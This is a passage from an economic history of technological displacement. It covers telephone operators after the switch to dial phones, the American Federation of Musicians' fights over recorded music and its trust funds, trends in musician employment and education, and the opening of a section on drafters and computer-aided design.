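Neither the Washington study nor the British count can separate the machine's effect from everything else that was happening to workers. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) comes much closer for telephone operators, another group who lost their jobs in these decades. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women had this job. AT&T, the main telephone company, hired no Black operators until after 1940.

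Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves. Switching an exchange to dial took a few minutes and removed most of the local operators' work. A smaller staff stayed to handle long-distance, information and emergency calls.

Cities switched to dial telephones at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing city ten miles away, waited until March 1939. We can therefore use the experience of Lowell's operators in the meantime to estimate reasonably well what would have happened to operators in Lawrence without dialing. A similar comparison for theater musicians would be difficult, because sound equipment reached most American theaters within about three years.

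Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changeovers. They focused on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually changed to dialing all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so. Larger cities tended to change earlier, so they adjusted for city size.

Individual women were harder to follow because most took a new surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, whose users had linked their relatives to census records, to follow 27,473 operators from the 1920 or 1930 census to the next one. This was about 17 percent of the operators they looked for, and they weighted the results to correct for differences between the women they could and could not trace.

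They also followed working women of the same race and similar age who lived near the operators and had the same marital status. These neighbors made it possible to remove local changes, such as a recession that hurt every working woman in a city. The calculation is:

effect of dialing = (operators − neighbors in cities that changed) − (operators − neighbors in cities that did not)

For example, in cities that kept manual service, operators were 24.6 percentage points more likely than their neighbors to be working as telephone company operators ten years later. In cities that changed to dialing, the gap was 15.9 points. Dialing therefore reduced the gap by an estimated 8.7 points, or about a third. The table gives this and two other effects in percentage points.

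| Age at the first census | Still a telephone company operator | Working at all | In a lower-paying occupation, if working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | −5.0 | −4.1 | +7.4 |
| 21 to 25 | −7.4 | −2.6 | +12.5 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | −6.6 | +9.0 |
| All ages | −8.7 | −4.2 | +10.5 |

Women over 25 lost the most, since they were the most likely to have stayed in the job. About half of those displaced in this age group stopped working. When Feigenbaum and Gross compared each operator only with her own matched neighbors, the employment effects for women under 26 were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the shift of women over 25 into lower-paying occupations was also uncertain.

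Few of the former operators found related work. The switch to dialing raised their chance of having another job in the telephone industry by only one percentage point, and it had no clear effect on their chance of operating a switchboard for an employer outside it. In Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*, Feigenbaum contrasts these results with the company's public talk of retraining. He also quotes a 1925 newspaper that made light of the job losses in Indianapolis because 25 of the 250 operators were about to marry. The published study found no clear effect on marriage among younger operators and only weak evidence of an increase among older ones.

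The censuses were ten years apart, so they miss much of what the Washington interviews show. A woman who spent two years out of work and then found a similar job would appear unaffected. The measure of pay is also crude. It assigns each woman the median earnings of women in her occupation in 1940, so it would miss a pay cut for someone who stayed in the same occupation.

Feigenbaum and Gross summarize a 1933 report by Ethel Best of the federal Women's Bureau on 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 51 of them (65 percent) had work, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less afterward. Of these, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, including 10 in retail and 8 in clerical jobs. Among the Washington musicians who stayed in the city and could be traced, 70 percent had some work, but more than a third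 of these had only part-time work in music. The telephone company could also offer some operators jobs at exchanges in other cities, while cinema owners had few other jobs for musicians. The organist who became an usher took a large pay cut to stay.

### The young women who came after

A follow-up study of dismissed workers leaves out people who would have entered the occupation later. Telephone companies had hired many young women because up to 40 percent of operators left each year. These openings disappeared quickly. One exchange had 74 operators in training in 1925 and only one in 1927, the year it switched to dialing. Its experienced staff fell more slowly, from 214 in 1925 to 120 in 1930.

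In the smaller cities, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after the change. Older women held a growing share of the remaining jobs. Nationally, white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 68.5 percent of telephone company operators in 1920 and 27.8 percent in 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross studied what the next generation did instead by comparing women aged 16 to 25 in successive censuses, before and after each city switched to dialing, with women of the same ages in other cities. Dialing reduced the share of all young women who worked as operators by 0.66 percentage points. The estimated effect on the share who had any job was +0.03 points, almost exactly zero. Marriage and school attendance did not change measurably either.

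This result is uncertain. The employment estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, which includes a loss as large as the fall in operator jobs. The evidence suggests that young women found other work, but it doesn't rule out that many did not.

The changes in other occupations support the more favorable reading. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.81 points and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.52. Women aged 21 to 25 moved into secretarial and restaurant work in similar numbers, and the average pay of their occupations hardly changed. Those aged 16 to 20 moved mainly into restaurants, and the average pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

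Feigenbaum and Gross think that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Cheaper telephone service is an unlikely explanation, because telephone rates usually rose after the change. Young women do not seem to have pushed other groups out of these jobs. Wages show no clear decline, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

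New jobs were less dependable where the economy was weak. In the cities hit hardest early in the Depression, young women's employment fell after the change to dialing. It also held up less well in cities that depended on manufacturing, where employers hired mainly men. The Washington musicians lost their jobs a year into the Depression, when employers had less reason to find new uses for them.

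## How the musicians' union sought payment for recorded music, 1929 to the 1960s

While dismissed theater players looked for other work, the American Federation of Musicians bargained, advertised and picketed to save or replace their jobs, with little success. From 1943 it instead demanded a payment on every record sold, to fund live performances by musicians.

### Contracts, advertisements and pickets

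Existing contracts had delayed dismissals in Washington and other cities, though some theaters paid to end theirs early. Once the contracts expired, the union had little left to bargain with. Its president, Joseph Weber, admitted in 1931 that it could no longer strike successfully, according to *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the union (Leiter, 1953).

Some locals, particularly the one in St. Louis, wanted members to stop recording for films, which would have left the studios without soundtracks. Weber thought the studios would respond by offering the players they needed a guaranteed annual salary to leave the union. He was probably right, since the studios needed only a few hundred players and already paid them about $500 a week. The union's conventions of 1928 and 1929 rejected a ban.

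Weber appealed to the public instead. Late in 1929 the union began a campaign against "canned music" in theaters, buying space for cartoons and messages in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. It argued that mechanical music debased the art, and avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. In 1930 it invited readers to join a Music Defense League by signing a coupon that opposed the removal of live music from theaters. The union received more than three million coupons.

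The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years, about as much as all the country's theater musicians earned in one week of 1929. Leiter thinks it slowed the job losses but gives no evidence. To show that it kept up public interest in live music, he cites a New York newspaper's interviews with six people, five of whom wanted the orchestras back. Signing a coupon took almost no effort, and people who signed could still buy tickets to sound films.

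Other efforts did no better. Locals in more than 120 cities held a Living Music Day, supplying free bands to shops that advertised in a local newspaper, but few repeated it. At the federal government's request, the union tried sharing the remaining theater work by giving each regular player's place to an unemployed musician every fourth week. Employers complained that the substitutions disrupted their orchestras, the regular players resented losing a quarter of their work, and the union dropped the plan in 1934. In 1936 and 1937 locals picketed cinemas, and 200 members held a sit-in at the Palace in New York, but these protests gained no permanent jobs. By 1950 American theaters employed 4,085 musicians, including 18 organists.

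### Jobs at radio stations

Radio stations employed musicians but could also broadcast records. The union got the phrase "for home use only" onto record labels and encouraged lawsuits to test whether stations had to obey it. Pennsylvania's supreme court sided with the musicians. But in 1940, a federal appeals court ruled that an orchestra leader's control over a record ended with its sale.

James Petrillo, the head of the Chicago local, preferred to stop recording. He argued that musicians differed from other workers who lost their jobs to machines, because they made their own replacement whenever they recorded. In December 1936 he announced that, starting the following February, Chicago members would need the local's permission to record. He recognized that the work could move to other cities, but his ban pushed Weber into threatening a national ban and a radio strike.

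The threat produced jobs for a while. The networks and their affiliated stations had been spending $3.5 million a year on musicians and agreed to spend another $2 million. In 1938 the independent stations agreed to spend 5.5 percent of their 1937 advertising sales above $15,000 on musicians, with the smallest stations exempt. The Justice Department then advised that these agreements were illegal, and they lapsed in 1940. The number of radio stations kept growing while the number of musicians on their staffs fell.

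### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

Petrillo became the union's national president in June 1940. On August 1, 1942, he stopped its members from making records, except for the government's war effort. He offered to allow records for home use only, but the courts had already made such a limit unenforceable. In February 1943 he instead asked the record companies to pay a fee on each record into a union fund for reducing unemployment among musicians. The companies refused to support people they had never employed.

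The companies could wait because they had stockpiled recordings and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press. Singers also recorded with vocal groups instead of orchestras, which helped them overtake the big bands in popularity. The public disliked the ban. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 1942, 73 percent wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo and 12 percent did not. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* quotes a New Republic editorial that called the ban one of the "flattest attempts to halt technological progress" in union history.

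Competition between the companies decided the outcome. Decca settled in September 1943, and most of the others followed. Columbia, RCA Victor and the NBC network's recording division held out and took their case to the National War Labor Board, a federal agency that handled wartime labor disputes. In June 1944 the Board ordered the musicians back to work. Petrillo refused, and in October he turned down a request from President Roosevelt. By then Decca was recording almost all the new songs, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor and signed with Decca. Columbia and RCA Victor gave in that November, more than 27 months after the strike began.

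Weber's old fear that employers would hire players away from the union did not come true. Most professional musicians depended mainly on live engagements, and anyone who broke the ban risked losing access to every unionized hall and club.

Under the new contracts, companies paid from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record (0.7 percent of the price) to five cents on a two-dollar record (2.5 percent). They also paid 2.5 percent on records priced above two dollars. Companies that rented libraries of recorded music to radio stations paid 3 percent of their rental income. About 600 companies eventually accepted these terms.

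The payments did little to address radio stations' use of records, which had worried the union most. According to Leiter, homes accounted for about 80 percent of record sales, jukeboxes for 19 percent and radio stations for 1 percent. Most of the money therefore came from records for home use, which the union had not opposed. A station could buy a two-dollar record and play it every day for a year, and the fund would still receive only five cents.

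### The Lea Act, the Taft-Hartley Act and the second ban

Petrillo also kept pressing radio stations to hire musicians. If an affiliated station refused, he could withdraw musicians from its whole network. When amateurs or outsiders played, the union collected standby fees from stations for union musicians who did not play. Congress might have tolerated these practices for longer if Petrillo had not also opposed broadcasts by student musicians.

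In July 1942 Petrillo made NBC cancel a series of concerts by the student orchestra of the National Music Camp at Interlochen, Michigan, which had broadcast on the network since 1930. According to the camp, professional musicians gained nothing because NBC filled the time with a studio orchestra it already employed. In early 1944 Petrillo boasted to his members that no school orchestra would play on the networks without the union's permission. The camp's president sent the statement to a Senate committee.

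Congress responded in April 1946 with the Lea Act, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed, pay for work nobody did, pay for using recordings, or drop noncommercial educational programs. The penalty was up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Petrillo tested the law by calling a strike at a Chicago station that had three musicians and refused to hire three more. The Supreme Court upheld the law five to three in 1947, but the trial judge later acquitted Petrillo.

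Leiter considers the Lea Act the union's worst setback of the 1940s. The act ended standby fees, and stations cut their musical staffs. In 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians year-round, and these jobs supported 2,450 people. Staff positions in radio were the nearest replacement for theater jobs, and the union had lost its main way of creating them.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a general labor law, threatened the recording fund. It allowed employers to pay into a welfare fund only if they shared control of it equally with the union and the money benefited their own employees and their families. The musicians' union controlled its fund alone, and most of the people the fund paid had never worked for a record company.

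When the recording contracts expired at the end of 1947, Petrillo called a second ban. It was weaker than the first because the large companies had stockpiled enough music for several years, although they could not record new hits, and because imported and bootleg records increased in 1948. The companies were willing to keep paying if the law allowed it, and they signed new contracts with the union on December 14, 1948.

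The contracts set up the Music Performance Trust Fund under an independent trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum. The companies appointed him, and the Secretary of Labor would choose his successors. He had to spend the money on free public performances and could hire musicians outside the union. Because the fund formally served the public, the rule about whose employees could benefit apparently did not apply. The Attorney General and the Labor Department's chief lawyer approved the arrangement. Companies now paid from 1 percent of the price for records under a dollar to 2.5 percent for those over two dollars.

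The redesign changed who controlled the money more than how it was used. Heinl News Service (1949) quotes Rosenbaum praising the union for having run the old fund as "a public service and not a feed bag". He modeled his own procedures on the union's.

### What the money paid for

The union started spending the first fund in February 1947. Each local received $10.43 for every member in good standing, but the three largest locals received only $2 for each member above 5,000. The locals then hired their own members to play at hospitals, schools and other public places, most often for teenage dances. Some members complained that locals favored particular musicians, who were not always unemployed.

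The table compares this fund with the trust fund that replaced it. An engagement is one musician's paid appearance. The figures for the first fund come from Leiter. For the second, the counts of performances and engagements come from Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956), and the spending comes from a Reader's Digest article of the same year. The last column shows the money divided by the union's membership, which was 216,000 in 1947 and 260,000 in 1956.

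| Fund | Spending | Performances | Engagements | Per engagement | Per union member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording and Transcription Fund, 1947–50 | $4.5 million | 19,000 | 450,000 | $10 | $21 |
| Music Performance Trust Fund, 1955 | $2.08 million | 23,000 | 179,000 | $11.60 | $8 |

Reader's Digest described the 179,000 as beneficiaries and mocked the $11.60 as an unemployment benefit. Variety said the same number counted jobs. If Variety is right, a musician who played ten concerts was counted ten times, so fewer people were paid, and they received more on average than Reader's Digest claimed.

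The sums were small compared with the wages musicians had lost. The first fund's entire spending would have covered about five weeks of the 1929 theater payroll. Radio's 2,450 staff musicians earned $10.75 million in 1949, or about $4,400 each. At that rate, the trust fund's 1955 spending would have paid for about 470 full-time jobs. The trust fund was growing, and Variety expected it to allocate nearly $4 million in the year ending June 1957, or about $15 per union member.

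The union also spread the money widely. It admitted almost anyone who could play an instrument, and by one estimate only 32,400 of its members in 1947 lived entirely from music. More than 86,000 had stopped playing. But the payment on records was too small to replace a living even if only the 32,400 had shared it. Each would have received about $139 of the $4.5 million, less than two weeks' pay for a Washington theater musician in 1931.

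### The revolt of the recording musicians

The fund did not pay musicians for the records they made. Many of these musicians lived in Los Angeles, where the allocation formula also put them at a disadvantage. Under the 1947 rules, a local with 16,500 members, the size of the Los Angeles local in 1956, would have received about $4.55 per member.

They argued that the fund was spending their wages. Union officials replied that the companies paid the royalties and that members contributed nothing. The officials' reply is plausible for the 1940s, when Petrillo won a 37.5 percent raise for recording sessions while the companies were also paying into the fund. It is much less convincing for 1954. *For the Record* (Burlingame, 1997), a history published by the recording musicians' own association, says that these players won a 10 percent raise that year, their first in eight years, and that all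 of it went to the trust fund. *Variety* also reported the local's complaint that the companies had agreed to pay more into the fund instead of giving a raise.

In June 1955 the union redirected another payment, the $25 that each musician received when a studio sold an old film to television. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting, the dissidents pointed out that other creative contributors to these films still got extra money.

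The union's terms for television may have lost Los Angeles even more work. Under a 1951 agreement, producers of filmed programs had to pay 5 percent into the trust fund if they used union musicians. Leiter describes this as a share of the income from leasing the films, while Burlingame describes it as a share of the program's budget, due before the producer could hire anyone. On a $50,000 program, 5 percent of the budget would be $2,500, enough to pay about 60 musicians for a three-hour session at the phonograph rate. The charge was meant to help musicians, but it made hiring them more expensive. Producers could avoid it by using music recorded abroad, and by 1955 about four-fifths of filmed programs used such "canned" music.

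In February 1956 about 2,800 members of the Los Angeles local met and voted to replace their president, who supported Petrillo, with Cecil Read, a studio trumpeter. The national union expelled Read and several of his supporters that June. The dissidents filed four lawsuits claiming more than $15 million. In *Atkinson v. Superior Court* (Traynor, 1957), the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's courts could decide who had a right to the payments, although the trustee was in New York. It did not decide whether the money was wages. The parties eventually settled the lawsuits for about $3.5 million.

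In March 1958, while the union was on strike against the film studios, Read's group founded a rival, the Musicians Guild of America. Time reported that Hollywood's film musicians chose the guild to represent them in July, by 580 votes to 484. Petrillo had already announced his retirement.

The Guild quickly reached an agreement with the studios, giving up the 5 percent charge in return for at least one recording session for every 13 episodes of a filmed television series. According to Burlingame, foreign soundtracks almost disappeared from television within two years. Removing the charge probably helped, but so did a separate union agreement with another producer that guaranteed $2 million in wages. Recording musicians had gained more control over their pay, but the Guild also accepted the end of the studios' staff orchestras, which had employed about 300 musicians under contract in some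 of the steadiest jobs left in music. Players would now work from one engagement to the next.

The Federation won back the right to represent studio musicians in 1960, by 473 votes to 408. By then it had adopted several of the Guild's ideas. In September 1961 its new president, Herman Kenin, promised to seek half of the record companies' trust fund payments for the musicians who made the records. He also promised them a vote on their contracts and an advisory committee, and in return the Guild dissolved.

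### A lasting payment without steady jobs

This was arguably a victory, because the payments continued after Petrillo and spread to other kinds of work. Leiter treats the 1943 and 1944 contracts as the beginning of many welfare funds in American industry. The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022) describes itself as the ancestor of all the Federation's pension and residual funds. Residuals are further payments to musicians when someone reuses their recorded work. Burlingame instead credits the Guild with forcing the union to create its pension fund in 1959. Both accounts can be largely right, because the bans got companies to pay according to sales, and the revolt secured more of the benefit for the people who made the recordings.

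The trust fund also continued to pay for live music. In 2004 it sponsored 11,000 performances and paid musicians $10 million, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*.

In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the recording musician Jay Berliner argues that most recipients of the fund's money were at best part-time players who earned their living outside music. He also repeats the charge that Petrillo used the money to win votes from small locals. Rosenbaum had denied that the union ran the earlier fund this way, but paying locals according to their membership would have made the fund popular with them even without abuse. The fund also did little for a theater organist who needed a weekly wage, since it paid for single engagements and reserved nothing for people who had lost theater jobs.

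The union never got radio stations to pay each time they broadcast a record. Hickey (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, described two opposing proposals that Congress was still considering in December 2025. One would require broadcast stations to pay for the recordings they play, and the other declares that Congress should impose no such charge.

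## Who could earn a living by performing, from the 1940s to the 2020s

The Music Performance Trust Fund paid musicians by the engagement, and most other performing work came to be paid the same way as theaters, radio stations and film studios gave up their staff orchestras. The occupation still survived. In 2023, about 230,000 Americans worked mainly as musicians or were looking for such work, compared with the 165,000 musicians and music teachers counted in the 1930 census.

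### Counts of musicians since 1910

The table's figures up to 1930 come from the Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics 1930 and 1940*, those for 1970 to 1990 from Ellis and Beresford's *Trends in Artist Occupations* (1994), and the latest from the National Endowment for the Arts' *Who Are the Artists?* (2025). The last column is each count divided by the country's population.

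| Year | Who was counted | Number | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Musicians and music teachers | 139,112 | 151 |
| 1920 | Musicians and music teachers | 130,165 | 123 |
| 1930 | Musicians and music teachers | 165,044 | 134 |
| 1970 | Musicians and composers | 99,533 | 49 |
| 1980 | Musicians and composers | 140,556 | 62 |
| 1990 | Musicians and composers | 148,020 | 60 |
| 2023 | Musicians, music directors and composers | 230,000 | 69 |

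The drop from 134 to 49 does not measure the effect of recording, because the counts were not made the same way. The National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts agency, left music teachers out of its 1970 figures, while the earlier counts include them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2006) also warns that every census of the twentieth century classified occupations differently. The early censuses recorded people's usual occupation, so a violinist without work still counted as a musician. This helps explain why the 1930 figure is 27 percent higher than the 1920 figure, even though theaters had dismissed thousands of players by then.

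The definitions since 1970 are close enough to compare. The number of musicians more than doubled from 1970 to 2023, growing faster than the population mostly because a larger share of Americans now work. Musicians made up about one in 800 of the labor force in 1970 and nearly the same share in 2023. Their numbers grew by 41 percent in the 1970s but only 5 percent in the 1980s. Their median age rose from 30 to 36 during the 1980s, far more than the labor force's as a whole, which suggests that few young musicians were entering.

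Another federal series, which counts jobs instead of people, shows no recent growth. Musicians and singers held 176,200 jobs in 2010, according to Labor Department data cited in Guitar World's *Nearly 1 In 1,000 Americans Is a Working Musician*. The number was 187,600 in 2018, according to the 2019 edition of the government career guide *Musicians and Singers*, and 169,800 in 2024.

None of these figures measures how many people earned a living from music. The census records only the job at which a person works the most hours, so it counts a guitarist who plays ten hours a week and has no other job. Ellis and Beresford found that only 24 percent of musicians and composers in the 1990 census, or about 35,000 people, worked full time all year, compared with 49 percent of all professionals. By one estimate, 32,400 members of the musicians' union lived entirely from music in 1947, when the population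 was much smaller. The two figures use different definitions, but they suggest that full-time work in music did not keep pace with the population.

### Where the work remained

A soundtrack replaced everything the cinema orchestra did. Recordings have been a less complete substitute at church services and weddings, where the players can follow what is happening in the room and many people want to see them. The current edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide, *Musicians and Singers*, lists 47 percent of the 2024 jobs as self-employed, 35 percent in religious, civic and similar organizations, 14 percent in performing arts companies and related businesses, and 3 percent in schools and colleges. The 35 percent in religious, civic and similar organizations amounts to about 59,000 jobs, three times the number of theater musicians who paid the union's tax in 1928–29. But a church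 job may be a few hours on Sunday, while a theater job was usually a full week's work.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that musicians still depend on live audiences. The number of musicians fell from 225,000 in 2019 to 206,000 in 2021 and recovered by 2023. The National Endowment for the Arts thinks it is reasonable to attribute part of the decline to the loss of live performances.

Musicians with wage jobs earned a median of $42.45 an hour in May 2024, compared with $23.80 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Yet Data USA's *Musicians and singers* lists musicians' average annual earnings as $39,480, compared with $69,878 nationally. At the median hourly rate, a musician would earn $39,480 in about 930 hours, less than half of a full-time year. The comparison is rough because the hourly figure leaves out the self-employed, but it suggests the main problem is a shortage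 of paid hours. Some musicians also have other income to live on. In 2023, 21 percent of musicians were 65 or older, compared with 7 percent of all workers.

### Rosen's theory of superstars

Earnings in music are also very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone earns the same and 1 means one person earns everything, Data USA puts musicians and singers at 0.608 and the whole workforce at 0.474. Differences in hours worked explain some of this. "The Economics of Superstars", a 1981 paper by the economist Sherwin Rosen, offers another reason.

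Rosen's argument starts from the fact that two mediocre concerts are no substitute for one excellent one. Listeners will choose the better performer even when the difference is small. When people can hear music only in concert halls, the best singer can fill only so many seats, and everyone else has to hear another singer. Broadcasts and recordings let the best singer reach listeners everywhere at little extra cost, so a small advantage with each listener adds up to a very large income. Local singers lose listeners who previously had no better choice, and some stop singing for a living.

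Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, uses a version of the theory that makes it possible to calculate the result. The best performer gets the largest stage, the second best gets the second largest, and so on. Let p be the share of performers who are at least as good as a given person, so p is 0.01 for someone who just makes the top 1 percent. Talent is proportional to p^(−β), where a higher β means larger differences between performers. Similarly, α measures how much stages differ in size. The last quantity, φ, is high when large audiences are expensive to serve. Earnings are then proportional to:

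p^(−(α + β)/φ)

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. A performer who just makes the top 1 percent is 26 percent more talented than one who just makes the top 10 percent. If φ is 2, the better performer earns twice as much as the other. If broadcasting lowers φ to 1, the better performer earns four times as much as the other, although neither has become more talented. These values are illustrative, and the mechanism does not depend on them.

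*Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005) disputes Rosen's view that stars owe their position to greater talent. In Adler's theory, people enjoy music more when they know the artist and can discuss the work with others, so a performer who gains a small lead in fame can become a star even if others are equally good. Both theories predict that a few performers will earn very high incomes, but in Adler's, a musician can't count on becoming one of them by practicing more.

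### What local television did to entertainers' earnings

Rosen's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure talent directly. Koenig avoided the problem by studying what happened to earnings when local audiences suddenly grew. Early television stations mostly filmed live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave entertainers in that city a much larger audience. In an earlier draft, Koenig estimated that a station nearly tripled the audience of top entertainers.

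The study covers 722 local labor markets in the censuses from 1940 to 1970. It compares places that gained stations with places that did not, before and after the stations opened. The entertainers were musicians, actors, dancers, athletes and a miscellaneous group. The government ranked places for stations by fixed characteristics such as population, which made it less likely that stations opening first where entertainers were already prospering would bias the comparison. In 1948 it stopped issuing licenses for four years after finding an error in its model of signal interference. The places that narrowly missed getting a station provided a check, because any local boom in entertainment should have appeared there too.

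A local station doubled the share of entertainers who were in the top 1 percent of all American earners, from about 4 percent to 8 percent. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. The number between the 90th and 95th percentiles rose less. The number of entertainers fell between the 25th and 90th percentiles and rose in the bottom quarter. There was no rise at the top in cities that missed out on a station, or among doctors, engineers and managers in the cities that got one.

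Entertainers lost work wherever people could watch television, including places where no shows were filmed. Koenig estimates that a television signal reduced local employment of entertainers by 13 percent. This estimate is less certain than the result for top earners. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 percent to 22 percent, and it just misses statistical significance when the calculation allows for differences in local population. The check using blocked stations found no loss, but it was so imprecise that it could have missed a loss of about 10 percent.

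Television mainly benefited people who were already successful. Koenig traced 1950 television stars back to the 1940 census and found that about 60 percent had already been in the top tenth of earners. Their advantage depended on local filming, which videotape made unnecessary after 1956. By 1970 the cities with early stations no longer had unusually many top earners. The organist Korla Pandit had starred in a show on a Los Angeles station several days a week. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at events such as mall openings.

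The study combines musicians with four other groups, so it can't show how much musicians gained or lost. It also measures the effect of television, which arrived after radio and records had already widened musicians' audiences. Still, it is much better evidence of that effect than a rise in inequality over the same years would be, because many other things changed American earnings between 1940 and 1970.

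### Why the big bands declined

Swing bands, which usually had a dozen or more players, were one of the main sources of full-time work outside theaters. They multiplied from the late 1930s into the 1940s, according to the careers site Vault. Around the end of 1946, several famous leaders, including Tommy Dorsey and Woody Herman, broke up their bands.

A federal tax on customers' bills at places with dancing or singing is a more plausible cause of the bands' decline than television, the recording ban or wartime conditions. The tax rose from 5 to 30 percent in April 1944, fell to 20 percent later that year and remained in place after the war. Television can't have started the decline, since few cities had a station before 1948, though it may have made a recovery harder. The recording ban of 1942 to 1944 helped singers overtake the bands, but it ended two years before the breakups. The war also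 took players into the armed forces, and shortages of gasoline and tires made touring difficult. These problems eased in 1945, so they don't explain why so many bands failed afterward.

Cost probably mattered more. With microphones and electric instruments, five musicians could fill a dance hall with sound, and a hall that switched from a 16-piece band to a five-piece one had 11 fewer people to pay. Young listeners were also turning to singers and smaller groups, so a hall owner might not lose customers by switching. But these causes overlapped and affected the whole country at once, so, unlike with television, there is no unaffected group of cities to use for comparison.

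Only some of these losses were displacement by technology. An amplifier does part of the work of extra players, and a jukebox can do all the work of a band. But a band that lost its audience to a singer lost it to another performer rather than to a machine, even if records and radio had helped make the singer famous.

### What a newcomer needed

Recording raised the standard for a small group of jobs. Studios paid orchestras by the session, and one player's mistake could spoil a take, so players had to read unfamiliar music almost perfectly at sight. Cinema pianists had often worked without rehearsal too, but they could improvise, and the audience forgot a wrong note. Hollywood's studios kept only about 300 musicians under contract in the 1950s. Even with a diploma, a newcomer needed exceptional sight-reading skills and a recommendation from people who already worked there.

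Orchestras select players by audition. Many put a screen between the applicant and the panel in the first rounds, so the panel judges only the playing. *Musical Chairs*, VanWaeyenberghe's study of the supply of and demand for orchestral musicians over 28 years, reports hundreds of applicants for every advertised opening. Most people who can compete at this level have spent years in advanced training, often at a conservatory or university, and have a degree even if orchestras don't require one.

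The government's description of the degree requirement for classical and opera performers has become less strict. According to the 2012 edition of *Musicians and Singers*, they "typically need at least a bachelor's degree". The 2019 edition states that many of them have one, and the current edition states that they "may choose" to earn one. Auditions have probably not become easier. The 2012 edition may have described a degree that most performers had as one they needed.

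Popular musicians need no formal qualifications to find an audience. For the occupation as a whole, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists the typical entry-level education as "no formal educational credential", along with long-term on-the-job training.

School teaching is the exception, because it typically requires a bachelor's degree and a state teaching license, however well the musician plays. A degree was therefore worth having for a musician who wanted a regular salary after the theater and radio jobs had gone, even if bandleaders never asked for one.

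### Why so many musicians have degrees

Ellis and Beresford found that musicians were better educated than other workers in 1990, and the National Endowment for the Arts' *What Do Artists and Other Cultural Workers Study as Undergraduates?* (2025) found the same for 2023.

| Year | Level of education | Musicians | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Some college or more | 75% | 52% |
| 2023 | Bachelor's degree or higher | 58% | 38% |
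| 2023 | Master's degree or higher | 24% | 15% |

The 1990 and 2023 figures measure different things, so they don't show whether musicians' lead in education has grown. The lead for artists as a whole, a group that includes designers and writers, has recently narrowed. The share of artists with a bachelor's degree rose from 61 to 64 percent between 2015 and 2023, while the share of all workers with one rose from 32 to 38 percent.

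Among musicians with degrees, 46 percent majored in music and another 13 percent in education. About 27 percent of all musicians therefore have a bachelor's degree in music, and about 24 percent have one in a subject other than music or education. If recording had made performance require a college education, most musicians with degrees should have studied music. The 24 percent with degrees in other subjects fit a general spread of college education much better than a new requirement in music. These figures cover only a person's first major, not the subject of any later degree, so a pianist who studied history and then took a master's in performance is counted under history.

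Pay also suggests that employers do not need jazz musicians to have degrees. If they did, a degree should bring higher earnings, but Teachers College, Columbia University's *New Teachers College Study Details the Lives of Jazz Musicians* reports that jazz musicians earn less than the national average for their level of education. However, people may accept low pay to play jazz, which weakens this evidence.

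The College Board's *Musicians and Singers* reproduces answers to a government survey that seem to contradict the official statement that no credential is necessary. Asked what education the job needs, about 60 percent of respondents named a bachelor's degree or higher, and 31 percent named high school or less. However, 58 percent of musicians have a bachelor's degree or higher, which is close to the 60 percent who said the job needs one, so respondents may have been describing their own education.

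Teaching explains part of the pattern, though less than it first appears to. The National Endowment for the Arts' *The Importance of a College Paper in the Arts to Artistic Success* found that four of the ten most common occupations among arts majors are in education. But the census counts a full-time school music teacher as a teacher, not a musician, so teacher certification can raise the share of musicians with degrees only through people who trained to teach and then mainly performed, or who taught on the side. The 13 percent who majored in education are probably the clearest evidence of this group, and they make up less than 8 percent of all musicians.

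Recording therefore doesn't seem to have raised the formal requirements for performers. The general growth of college education probably accounts for most of the degrees, and teaching for a smaller share. Recording may still have contributed indirectly. A young pianist in 1925 could learn by playing in a small cinema for wages, and a young trumpeter in 1940 could learn in a touring band. Once those jobs were gone, a music school, where students paid to learn, was one of the few places left where a beginner could play with others every day.

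## How computer-aided design changed the drafter's work, 1963 to 1990

Drawing offices, like small cinemas, paid beginners while they learned. Computer-aided design (CAD) threatened that arrangement because it was best at copying and correcting drawings, which beginners could also do. The change came slowly because only large organizations could afford CAD for most of its first twenty years.

### The drawing office

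A large drawing office had several grades of worker. Tracers copied finished pencil drawings in ink onto translucent cloth or film so the office could make blueprints from them. Detailers drew single parts with every dimension the workshop needed. Senior drafters, often called designers, worked out how the parts fitted together, and checkers looked for mistakes before a drawing left the office. A beginner usually started with tracing or small corrections, moved on to simple parts, then harder ones, and might eventually become a designer or checker. In a small office, one person did several of these jobs.

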